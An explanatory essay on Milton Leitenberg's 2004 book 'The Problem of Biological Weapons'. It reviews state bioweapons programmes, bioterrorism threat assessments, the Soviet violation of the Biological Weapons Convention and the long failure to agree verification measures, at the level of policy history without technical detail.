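# Milton Leitenberg's "The Problem of Biological Weapons" (2004) and the Verification of Arms Agreements

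## What does the book argue, and how was it received?

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms or toxins prepared for hostile use, together with the means to deliver them. A treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), has banned them since 1975. *The Problem of Biological Weapons* is a 206-page book by the American arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg on how well that ban was working. It appeared in Stockholm in August 2004. Its publisher, the Swedish National Defence College (2004), describes it in its catalogue as a set of studies written since 1999 to establish the status of biological weapons worldwide, how far they were spreading, how large a threat they posed and what governments were doing to control them.

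Leitenberg reproduces the ban's central clause, Article I, at the start of the book's last part, which is online in manuscript as *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. Under Article I, each member state undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins whose type or amount cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against an attack. In practice, those purposes include vaccines, detectors and ordinary medicine. Article I also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for peaceful purposes.

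So whether it is lawful to keep an organism depends on the purpose and the quantity. A laboratory may keep a small stock of a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, but a government that keeps a tonne of it has broken the treaty unless it can name a peaceful use for that much. Article I doesn't specify how much is too much, and the treaty created no body to carry out inspections.

Leitenberg trained in biology and chemistry and moved into arms control in 1966, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy, where he has worked since 1989. In 1968 he became the first American to join the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and he was on the team that produced its six-volume *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, whose title the 2004 book echoes. He later wrote, with two colleagues, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 921-page history that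 Carus (2014) thought anyone with even a passing interest in the subject should have to hand. In much of the 2004 book, Leitenberg attacks US policy, but he has also rejected a serious charge against the United States. After studying documents from Soviet archives, he concluded that the story of American germ warfare in Korea was a Chinese propaganda plot, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*.

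The book was hard to find in the United States. Its sequel, Leitenberg (2005), *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, was easier for Americans to get. The US Army War College published the sequel, which consists almost entirely of new material.

### The state programmes

Alan Pearson, who reviewed the book in 2005 for Issues in Science and Technology under the title *Bioweapons*, lists its subjects as national weapons programmes, bioterrorism, international control efforts, and American policy. The failure to verify the BWC is one part of this broader account. Much of Leitenberg's criticism is directed at how officials described the threat.

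Leitenberg has told the history of the state programmes several times, including in a 2001 talk, *Biological Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The most compact version is an article of 2011, Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons*. Its dates, filled out from other histories, give this picture of the main countries:

| Country | Offensive programme | Scale and character | Known use in war |
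|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | First World War | Covert sabotage, led largely by the General Staff | Against horses and other animals |
| Japan | About 1933 to 1945 | The most extensive attacks on record | In China, with mostly civilian victims |
| Britain | 1939 to about 1956 | Ended with no public statement | None |
| United States | 1943 to 1969 | Some 4,000 staff at Camp Detrick, Maryland | None |
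| Soviet Union | 1920s to at least 1992 | Dozens of institutes, tens of thousands of workers | None |
| Iraq | 1974 to the early 1990s | Large stocks of agents and delivery systems by 1991 | None |

Some of the entries in the table are uncertain because sources disagree. Leitenberg dates the start of the Soviet programme to 1928, while *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history article that is also the source for the Camp Detrick figure, dates it to 1925. Leitenberg holds that only Japan used biological weapons in the Second World War, but a briefing by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, also reports some clandestine use against Germany in Europe.

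The German operations, which Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)*, targeted the animals that Allied supply lines depended on. Leitenberg concludes that these operations and the Japanese attacks failed and had no military consequences. He is judging their military effect, however, and a short history from National Defense University Press points out that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese people killed by the Japanese attacks.

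Iraq's experience suggests how hard it would be for terrorists to develop biological weapons. By Leitenberg's account, Iraq's programme failed from 1975 until 1986 or 1987, when researchers the government had sent to Europe came home with graduate degrees. The programme took about a dozen years to get going even though it had a state's budget and didn't have to hide from anyone inside the country.

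### How many countries?

From 1988, US officials told Congress that the number of countries with offensive programmes had risen from four in 1972, when the BWC opened for signature, to ten. They named nine: Iraq, Egypt, Libya, Syria, Iran, the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Taiwan. The official total rose to twelve in 1997 and thirteen in 2001, but officials never named the added countries.

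Leitenberg complains in the book that the US government never published the evidence. In the manuscript of the last part, he adds that it also never used Articles V and VI of the treaty, which exist for raising and investigating suspected violations. A 2001 Pentagon study listed countries with biological weapons "capabilities", using the words "can", "may", "likely" and "believed to be". It mentioned no offensive activity by two important countries on the list, and Leitenberg reasonably asks why they were included.

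His best example is Cuba. In May 2002 John Bolton, then an Under Secretary of State, announced that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research and development "effort". When asked how an effort differed from a programme, a State Department colleague replied that a programme would suggest something much more substantial than what they had seen. By March 2004 Bolton conceded that the intelligence was "problematic" but still called Cuba a threat.

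The sequel, published a year after the book, reported that the official total had fallen by between a quarter and a third. Leitenberg gets this figure by removing four states from the count. South Africa had closed its programme by 1995, and Iraq had disbanded its own under pressure from UN inspections. American and British teams established at the end of 2003 that Libya had never had an offensive programme, though Bolton had claimed the year before that it did. Washington withdrew the charge against Cuba in 2004.

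The subtraction is uncertain because only Iraq and Libya were among the nine named countries. South Africa's programme had ended six years before the count reached thirteen, and nobody outside the government can say whether South Africa or Cuba was ever in the thirteen. Cuba also appeared again in the State Department's compliance report of August 2005, as Leitenberg notes. The overall decline is more certain than the exact fraction. Official estimates had fallen to six by 2006–07, and Leitenberg reported in a 2011 article that the State Department's latest compliance report no longer explicitly attributed an offensive programme to any country.

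Later scholarship based on open sources mostly supports this. It indicates that twenty-three states had, probably had or possibly had a programme at some time in the past century. Most programmes were small, and many were brief. The number active at once peaked at possibly eight in 1990, when officials were putting it at ten.

Leitenberg, however, relies on official figures for the decline after objecting to official figures for the rise. If the evidence behind the count of thirteen was too well hidden to trust, the evidence behind the count of six is no better. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction made the more modest claim that there is no public reporting that any country keeps a large programme, and that the US government cannot confirm that the old programmes have ended.

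### The bioterrorism argument

By 2004, the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed had shifted the American debate over biological weapons almost entirely from states to terrorists. The Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, was soon calling bioterrorism the greatest existential threat in the world. Leitenberg thought this a gross exaggeration. Pearson quotes him as calling a bioterrorist attack "an event of extremely low probability", though it might kill many people, depending on the agent, its quality and how the attackers spread it.

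The reasoning is empirical, based on who has attempted bioterrorism and what happened to them. The sequel draws on five databases covering nearly the whole twentieth century and separates real attempts from hoaxes and threats. Very little remains once the hoaxes are removed. One of the databases lists only one death in the United States from biological or chemical terrorism between 1900 and 2000.

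Two groups made the most serious attempts to produce biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, facilities and four years (1990 to 1994) without interference. It tried to make two biological agents but failed, and never obtained a dangerous strain of either. It did make a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, and killed people with it in 1994 and 1995, so a lack of will or general incompetence can't explain its biological failure. Leitenberg took Aum as proof that biological weapons were still hard to make, and the facts seem to support him over those who took it as proof that making them had become easy.

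The case of al-Qaida is less clear-cut. In December 2001, US forces near Kandahar in Afghanistan found scientific papers and letters, and a site nearby with some rudimentary equipment. The declassified pages, which Leitenberg studied, show that a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate gathered literature and tried to buy materials for the organisation but was unwilling to do the laboratory work. That work fell to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, whom the Malaysian authorities also arrested in December 2001. From these papers and what captured operatives told interrogators, Leitenberg concluded that the group never obtained a usable strain.

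In March 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence called al-Qaida's programme "extensive, well-organized" and more advanced than analysts had believed. It cited reporting that al-Qaida had acquired several agents, possibly as early as 1999, and had isolated cultures of one of them, but admitted doubts about the reporting's reliability. Leitenberg replied that this might add nothing of substance to the documents already public, though he allowed that new information might force a different assessment. Six years later his article described the effort as barely begun and its personnel as incompetent, citing only his own 2005 monograph in support. He may well be right, but he had hardened his tone without offering new evidence.

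Leonard Cole of Rutgers University, in a review titled *The problem of biological weapons* (Cole, 2005), cited a case that he thought weakened the claim that technical difficulty explains why biological attacks are so rare. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. More than 750 people fell ill and none died. The cult had no great scientific resources, and a nurse supervised the work. Cole warned that a more virulent organism might be released just as simply, with devastating effects.

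The first half of that is right, and it limits what Leitenberg can claim. Making several hundred people sick took little skill. The second half skips over the difficulty of getting "a more virulent organism". Aum tried and failed to get one, and so did al-Qaida, if Leitenberg reads the evidence correctly. Oregon shows that a small group can cause a nasty outbreak of food poisoning, but not that the same group could have caused the mass death predicted by the officials Leitenberg was arguing with.

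Pearson's more fundamental objection was to Leitenberg's reasoning, though he agreed that the likelihood of a significant attack was probably low and would stay so for some time. Leitenberg judges the future from trends in terrorist capability, but Pearson thought there were too few cases to show a trend. Leitenberg says little about new technology except that experts had been predicting a breakthrough for nearly twenty years and that states were better placed to exploit one. Pearson called this technically correct but too brief.

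The book's case is weakest where it relies on a handful of failures by two groups. These failures are good evidence of the obstacles the groups faced, but very little evidence of how long those obstacles will last. Both groups did not have enough of the right people. If some tool could replace those people, the failures would no longer be a guide to what other groups could do.

AI models are the obvious candidate for something that could lower the barrier on which Leitenberg's argument rests. In May 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced that the AI company Anthropic had put its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make biological and similar weapons, though it did not say it had shown that the model would. This is thin evidence that AI lowers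 the barrier, but evidence from groups that worked in the 1990s cannot settle the question.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted perhaps half a dozen letters containing anthrax spores to addresses in the United States. Twenty-two people became ill and five of them died. Cole, writing in 2005, counted these as the only recorded deaths from bioterrorism in the United States. Leitenberg could not say in the book who had sent the letters, and noted only that the US government suspected someone close to its own biodefence programme. In the sequel he still said that nobody could judge what the letters meant for terrorism until investigators had identified the sender.

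The FBI later named a 28-year veteran of the US Army's infectious-disease research institute as the sender of the anthrax letters. In a 2011 article, Leitenberg called this identification plausible and likely. If it is correct, the letters were the work of an insider with decades of experience, the right materials and excellent laboratories, rather than a step in a progression from Aum through al-Qaida to something worse.

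This helps Leitenberg's case a great deal, though perhaps less than he thinks. It fits his view that the skill is found in state programmes, but it also means that one person with that skill can kill without any state's orders. A country that greatly enlarges its biodefence workforce is training more people who have it. Leitenberg would accept this last point, since he uses it to argue against the spending, but it is harder to reconcile with a very low estimate of the threat from individuals.

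Cole also defended the press. Citing a survey of 8 November 2001, Leitenberg had blamed "massive and frequently misleading media attention" for the public's belief that bioterrorism was the most urgent health problem. Cole replied that alarm on that date was quite sensible, because a New York woman with no known contact with the spores had died a week earlier, and nobody yet knew how she had caught the disease or whether the outbreak was over. Overall, Cole judged the book uneven and provocative, and its subject important.

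### Alarm, money and the danger from states

Leitenberg argues in the book that officials exaggerated the threat, and that the alarm probably created some of the interest in biological weapons it warned about. His evidence for the second claim is one memorandum of April 1999, quoted in the sequel, from the computer of Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaida's second in command. The memorandum says of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeating how simply people could produce them.

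Such direct evidence of motive is rare, but this is one memorandum from one group. Aum began its work in 1990, some years before Americans worried much about bioterrorism, so a group can plainly come up with the idea on its own. The memorandum supports little more than the claim that exaggeration probably had some effect on terrorist interest. Going by Cole's summary, the book also uses the word "probably". The sequel makes the stronger claim that exaggeration was almost certainly the single greatest factor in provoking that interest.

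Cole reports that the US National Institutes of Health spent $340 million on bioterrorism research in 2002 and almost $1.7 billion a year, about five times as much, in 2003 and 2004. The book argues that this was out of proportion to spending on other areas of public health. For comparison, the sequel points out that malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS were killing about five million people a year worldwide.

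Yearly death tolls are not a fair test of preparation for a rare catastrophe, because it kills nobody in most years. Pearson makes a related criticism, that Leitenberg concentrates on likelihood and largely ignores vulnerabilities and consequences. He is equally critical of the other side, whose assessments tended to assume that an attack was certain and then describe the worst one imaginable. The comparison with influenza is harder to dismiss, because a flu pandemic is also rare and potentially catastrophic. By Leitenberg's figures, under the 2006 budget the National Institutes of Health would get $1.76 billion for biodefence research and spend $120 million on influenza.

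Leitenberg's last charge is that the enlarged biodefence programme might itself lead other governments to start or resume weapons work. He calls the spread of state programmes "the most serious threat in the long term". States have the staff, money and decades needed to develop these weapons, so his ranking did not depend on the number of programmes rising, and a year later he reported that the number had fallen. In Pearson's summary, Leitenberg fears that further state programmes would undermine the norm against these weapons and spread them widely, making their use by governments and terrorists more likely.

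He expected this partly because of secretive American research. His other reasons were that the BWC's members had not enforced the treaty even against clear violations, above all the Soviet one, and had failed to give it a means of verification.

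## Why did the treaty neither stop the Soviet programme nor gain a verification system?

Britain proposed a means of verification before the treaty existed. Its 1968 working paper, which Leitenberg quotes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, called for a ban on research aimed at producing biological weapons. It would have given civil health authorities access to any research that might lead to an accusation, and made the work "open to international investigation if so required". The full British draft of July 1969 repeated the ban on research aimed at production.

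The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971, then settled the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two powers deleted the research ban and the on-site inspections.

The Soviet motive for leaving out inspections is easy to find, since Moscow would not consider them on its own soil until 1986 (Leitenberg, 1996, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*). The American motive is less clear. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty existed, so Washington may have seen little point in a long fight over inspections. His decision memorandum also allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of these agents where defence required it, and a treaty ban on research might have covered that work, but it is only a guess that this influenced the American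 drafters.

Two weak procedures remained. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about problems. Under Article VI, a member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council and ask it to investigate. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Soviet Union was one of them, so it could block any inquiry into its biological weapons programme, which would soon be the largest in history.

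### The Soviet violation

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. The whole programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in March 1975.

By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet programme had four main parts. Three belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The fourth was Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation that disguised weapons work as ordinary biotechnology. Together they ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, as well as a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have started making thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order.

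The Soviet weapons seem modest for so large a programme. Leitenberg found evidence of aircraft sprayers and small bomblets, neither of which could have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska. Carus found it hard to believe that the programme had produced so little, and suspected gaps in the evidence. But part of the programme's momentum may have come from the scientists. Stalin's interference had wrecked Soviet biology, and according to Carus's summary, some enterprising biologists used the military's interest to get money to revive the field.

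Western governments knew very little about the Soviet programme. In a 1963 estimate, US intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union had an active research effort, but they could identify no factory for mass production. They added that existing vaccine plants could supply the agents in quantity, which meant that finding a plant would not reveal its purpose. Intelligence was still "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, according to the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

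In the spring of 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed more than sixty people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States correctly concluded that the spores had come from a biological weapons facility, but it could not prove this without access to the city and the patients. The US government began reporting Soviet violations to Congress in 1984.

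Leitenberg criticises the United States for never using Articles V and VI. This is a little harsh in the Soviet case, because Moscow would have vetoed an Article VI investigation. Still, even a vetoed complaint would have put the American evidence on record, and no member can veto a request for consultations under Article V.

American officials pressed Moscow much harder over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which broke a treaty on missile defence, than over biological weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that they told Moscow no new agreement on strategic weapons would be possible until it corrected the radar. By 1990 they were reporting that Moscow had let American experts visit sites connected with violations of the missile defence treaty and had begun to offer a few more details about Sverdlovsk. They were tougher about the radar presumably because the evidence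 was clearer. A satellite photograph can show a giant radar and which way it faces, but it cannot show whether a vaccine plant is making weapons.

### The defectors and the visits

In 1986 the Soviet ambassador told a conference of the treaty's members that his country had no biological weapons and did no work on them. Politburo documents show that by November the leadership was discussing what it called "Special Problems". It was considering whether to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the programme.

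The following October, Moscow submitted its first annual declaration under a new information exchange. It listed five Ministry of Defence laboratories but omitted the nominally civilian ones. These came to light in 1989, partly through a later Soviet declaration and partly through Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes and defected to Britain that October. The declared names would have meant little without an insider's account.

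Britain and the United States took up the Soviet programme with Moscow in March 1990. Over the next sixteen months or so, their leaders, foreign ministers and ambassadors raised it as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though the Politburo papers leave no doubt that he knew about it. Leitenberg notes that Gorbachev's own generals habitually lied to him, and that he was losing control of the country at the time.

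The two governments kept their protests mostly private. They were also negotiating with Gorbachev over Germany and over nuclear and conventional forces, and a public accusation might have helped the hardliners who wanted to remove him. Their choice was defensible, but it meant that Gorbachev faced almost no consequences for lying.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in January 1992, as he prepared to visit Washington. His phrase, "a lag in implementing" the treaty, understated twenty years of violations. In April he banned the work by decree and gave a committee a month to work out how to end it. The committee's chairman, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, was a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, and most of the officers who had run the biological programme kept their jobs.

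In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that their teams could visit one another's non-military biological sites at any time and go anywhere inside. They left access to military sites for later talks. American and British visitors in 1993 and 1994 found what officials described as "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose", much of it still linked to the Russian military. Two more defectors, in the winter of 1992 and the autumn of 1993, added to the suspicion that weapons work was continuing.

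Russia never opened the military sites. President Clinton raised the issue in Moscow in January 1994 and again at a summit that September. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to visits in August, but these had not taken place by May 1996, and the talks ended that year.

Western money worked better than the agreement did. Britain, the United States and their European partners paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and outsiders went inside and saw that the conversion was real. Nothing similar happened at the three main Ministry of Defence laboratories. American law tied aid for dismantling Russia's strategic weapons to its behaviour, but the president had only to certify that Russia was "committed to moving toward compliance". A president who wanted the nuclear work to continue could certify this while the laboratories remained closed to outsiders.

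### What the 2012 history changed

Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent about a decade on their history of the programme and interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists. They said they learned far more from interviews than from declassified official records. The book gave a much fuller picture of the institutes and their work. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which the researchers obtained in 2006, showed what Gorbachev had known.

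They also describe an American blunder. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, a double agent kept passing messages, now telling the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. A few months later, the Soviet leadership approved the great expansion of its own programme.

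In 2014, after interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the operation's messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty, although the timing suggests they might have. He added that the Central Committee papers never mention them. The 2012 book had called the operation "a horrendous mistake" and held that it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme.

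The lack of any mention in those papers is weak evidence, since the earliest dates from fifteen years after the decision. The interviews are better evidence, though officials recalling a secret decision decades later may not know, or may not say, what motivated Brezhnev's circle. The episode does establish that Moscow had no way to check the American renunciation either. Inspections would have let the United States prove that it had stopped, but Soviet negotiators helped to remove them from the treaty.

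### The attempt at repair

Members first tried yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), which they adopted in 1986 and expanded in 1991. These cover such things as vaccine plants, biodefence programmes, past weapons work and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checks them. Between 1987 and 1995 only 70 of the 139 members submitted any, and 11 took part every year, according to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* in Issues in Science and Technology.

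More members now report, with more than 110 of 186 doing so in 2024. But higher participation does not stop a government from lying in its declaration, as the Soviet Union did in 1987.

In 1992 and 1993 a panel of government experts, VEREX, studied whether verification was technically feasible. It concluded that declarations combined with on-site inspections could increase confidence and deter violations. The treaty's members then set up a negotiating group, which began work in 1995. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) reproduces the group's mandate, which called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible", two aims the negotiators never reconciled.

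Their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text in April 2001. It would have required each member to declare its biodefence work and the biotechnology facilities it could most easily turn to making weapons. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites to check the declarations. If a declaration raised questions, members could have sought clarification and perhaps a visit. The text also provided for short-notice investigations of serious suspicions, including at undeclared sites, and for field investigations wherever a member alleged the use of biological weapons.

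A binding protocol's declarations would have covered Soviet sites like Biopreparat's institutes, and inspectors could have caught false declarations. The power to investigate undeclared sites would have mattered more. But Russia promised access to its military laboratories in the 1990s and then stalled for years, and a government prepared to defy inspectors can do so under any agreement. A binding protocol would at least have made Russia's refusal a clear breach, which the other members could punish.

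The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, after an internal review found 37 serious problems. American officials argued that it would not catch violators and would give a false sense of security. They also said that inspections would burden drug and biotechnology companies and might expose trade and biodefence secrets. Other delegations replied that the text struck a reasonable balance between intrusion and secrecy. They considered continuing without the Americans but quickly decided against it.

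Leitenberg charges that Washington was protecting its own research. In its statement, the United States partly conceded this by naming national security information among the things at risk. Some of that research proved embarrassing when undeclared American biodefence projects came to light within weeks of the rejection. The main disagreement is over whether the government had a good reason to keep such work from inspectors.

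The United States officially objected that the protocol was both too weak and too intrusive. Both objections can be true of the same text, but they call for opposite changes, because inspectors with more power would catch more violators and also see more secrets. A government that makes both objections needs to suggest what it would accept instead, and the United States had no alternative system of inspections to offer.

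Donald Mahley, the ambassador who delivered the rejection, explained in 2010 that a protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders and that nobody had told the agencies to put serious effort into alternatives. The agencies did only enough work to find fault with other countries' proposals. This suggests neglect at least as much as a plan to hide something, so Leitenberg's charge seems incomplete.

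Dando and Whitby observe that some other states had seemed to delay the negotiations but became keen advocates of verification after the United States blocked the draft protocol. By then they could support it without risking having to accept it. Even with American support, the protocol might well have failed or been much weaker.

John Bolton told the members that November that the protocol was "dead, and is not going to be resurrected", and offered a package of voluntary measures instead. One would have strengthened the UN secretary-general's power, dating from 1987, to investigate alleged attacks, and removed a country's right to refuse an investigation. As Issues in Science and Technology pointed out, countries were unlikely to give up that right without a binding treaty. In the early 1980s, UN teams investigating alleged toxin attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan had reached no firm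 conclusion because the accused governments kept them out. The secretary-general's power also covered only the use of weapons, so it would not have helped against a programme like the Soviet one, which had built up its arsenal without using it in war.

### Accusations since 2022

Russia was the first treaty member to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, it called a consultative meeting under Article V over American-funded laboratories there. When that ended without agreement, it asked the Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes and got two, so it would have failed even without a veto.

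Moscow has continued to make the charge, and in June 2026 its Defence Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported it (Xinhua, *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs*, 2026). The ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases. Public health laboratories also study dangerous diseases, so the map is no better evidence than Cuba's "capability" was.

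U.S. accusations against Russia have also hardened since the compliance report that Leitenberg described in 2011. In April 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) stated that both Russia and North Korea had a biological weapons programme, and that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It cited costly renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viruses for weapons, and Russia's yearly declarations that it had "nothing new to declare".

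The accusation may well be correct, but renovation and secrecy are compatible with defensive work, and any stronger evidence is classified. As Leitenberg wrote in 2014, outsiders cannot know what goes on in the closed laboratories. He was also troubled that in 2012 Vladimir Putin had listed "genetic" weapons among Russia's future projects and had never explained the remark. The two governments held no talks on the subject in 2024.

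In October 2026 an employee died at a Russian plague research institute, and officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026) reported that the State Department officially asked Moscow for more information. A death in a laboratory is not evidence of weapons work, but forty-seven years after Sverdlovsk the United States still had to rely on Russia to answer honestly.

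### The working group and the AI proposal

Negotiations on the treaty restarted in 2022, when the United States said it was willing to explore "possible verification measures". The members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and verification is one of the group's seven subjects.

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening, whatever they thought of the technology. He reported that no expert in the field expected AI alone to fill the verification gap.

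Very little followed, and the United States submitted no working paper to the group's December session. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, spoke. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their CBM forms, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He raised verification in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI. The officials sidestepped a question about how to test such a system and maintain confidence in it.

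DiNanno's suggestions are sensible enough, and AI might also search public information for signs of a hidden programme, but none of this would get an inspector into a closed laboratory in Sergiyev Posad. AI can help people analyse evidence they already have, but the BWC's main problem since 1975 has been getting it.

The working group failed to finish its report that December, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting the following week. The draft included a proposal for another working group to develop verification measures, including legally binding ones. By the end of the August 2026 session, the delegates had made some progress on scientific advice but were still divided over controls on trade in biological materials. They had five negotiating days left before a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*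 (2026).

On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reminded the group in a video message that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

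## Can inspectors tell a weapons programme from a defensive one?

Inspectors who got inside a closed laboratory would still have to work out what its research was for. Leitenberg devotes the last part of the book to this problem, which he first studied for SIPRI in 1970 and returned to in *Research and Development in (C)BW* (1984). He concludes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that an outsider usually cannot tell whether a single research project, taken on its own, is offensive or defensive. A whole programme is often easier to judge, because it may include things that are clearly not vaccine research, such as filled bombs or a plant able to make tonnes of agent.

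Leitenberg's main example is a Russian institute that combined genetic material from two viruses. Ken Alibek, once deputy director of Biopreparat, said this was weapons work. The institute's officials admitted doing the experiment but said they wanted a better vaccine. Leitenberg thinks a Soviet weapons project of this kind almost certainly existed. Yet US Army scientists were using much the same technique to develop vaccines, and civilian researchers were using it against cancer, so no one could tell from the experiment alone who was right.

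Outsiders can also mistake defensive work for a weapons programme. In June 2001 a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused German military laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because they held bacteria with genes for antibiotic resistance. The bacteria had come from a Swedish defence laboratory and already carried those genes, which served as routine research markers.

In *Gene Wars* (1988), Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto examined 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon had funded between 1980 and 1986, and picked out 86 that seemed most explicitly offensive. They thought that 51 of these could help produce novel agents and that 23 could help defeat vaccines. But they didn't explain how they had decided, even though Leitenberg asked them repeatedly. Anyone managing a defence programme would reply that they need to find out whether their own vaccines can be defeated.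 Without the criteria, the figure of 86 mostly reflects the judgement of two suspicious readers.

### Intent, research and development

The usual approach is to ask about intent. Witnesses at a 1988 congressional hearing agreed that intent was the main difference between permitted and prohibited research. Leitenberg had reached a similar view in 1970, but he saw that it was circular, because observers infer a country's intent from its research and interpret that research according to what they already believe about the country. In 2002, for example, American officials told reporters that Cuba had been experimenting with anthrax, which the United States had itself been doing since 1969.

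Another approach is to allow research, which the treaty's drafters had cut from the text, and look for where development begins. But governments have never agreed on where that is. American agencies have their own definitions for statistics and budgets, but Leitenberg doubts that diplomats could adapt them. The United States also considers it lawful to develop a single munition to test defences against it. One suggestion he finds plausible is that a country crosses the line when it experiments with putting an agent, or a harmless substitute, into a munition or spraying device.

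Colonel David Huxsoll, who ran the US Army's infectious-disease research institute, gave the clearest scheme for telling the two apart in testimony to the Senate in 1989. In his account, vaccine makers and weapon makers use very similar laboratory techniques at first, though with different objectives. Later, vaccine makers weaken or kill the organism and seek approval from drug regulators, while weapon makers try to make it more harmful and more stable, produce far more of it, and find ways to spread it. Huxsoll said that the treaty clearly prohibited the weapon makers' later work.

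Huxsoll's scheme is useful because it focuses inspections on the later stages, but it has two weaknesses. When senators' staff questioned him, he relied partly on "program intent", the test that his scheme might have replaced. And within about a decade, his own government was doing some of the work he had classed as prohibited.

### What inspectors can look for

In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center drew up a list of about forty features that distinguish a weapons plant from a legitimate one. They cover funding and staff, buildings and security, technical matters, safety, and the flow of materials. A weapons plant typically has military funding, guard towers and no commercial product, and its output doesn't account for the raw materials it consumes. A legitimate plant typically has private funding, ordinary security badges and labelled goods.

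Leitenberg thought the list separated weapons plants from commercial ones reasonably well, but it is harder to separate them from biodefence laboratories. A biodefence laboratory may also have military funding, armed guards, dangerous microbes and no commercial product. Even a public health body such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention keeps foreign pathogens under high security. Another American list included microbiologists and vets among its indicators, but thousands of universities and hospitals employ them too.

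Inspectors also take a risk when they clear a country because an indicator is missing. Raymond Zilinskas, later Leitenberg's co-author, suggested in 1986 that the best single check on a country was to verify that its highest-security laboratories were doing no weapons work. But Iraq, which was building an offensive programme at the time, never had such a laboratory.

A bigger difficulty is that weapons sites are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 biological sites, 5 of them illicit, and that an indicator flags 90% of illicit sites and 10% of lawful ones. The second row shows what happens if inspectors act only when three independent indicators of this kind all flag a site.

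| Test | Illicit sites flagged, of 5 | Lawful sites flagged, of 995 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 4.5 | 99.5 | About 4% |
| Three independent indicators, all agreeing | 3.6 | 1.0 | About 79% |

Inspectors using one indicator would wrongly accuse about 22 lawful sites for every illicit one they found. Using three together would be far better, though inspectors would miss more than a quarter of the illicit sites.

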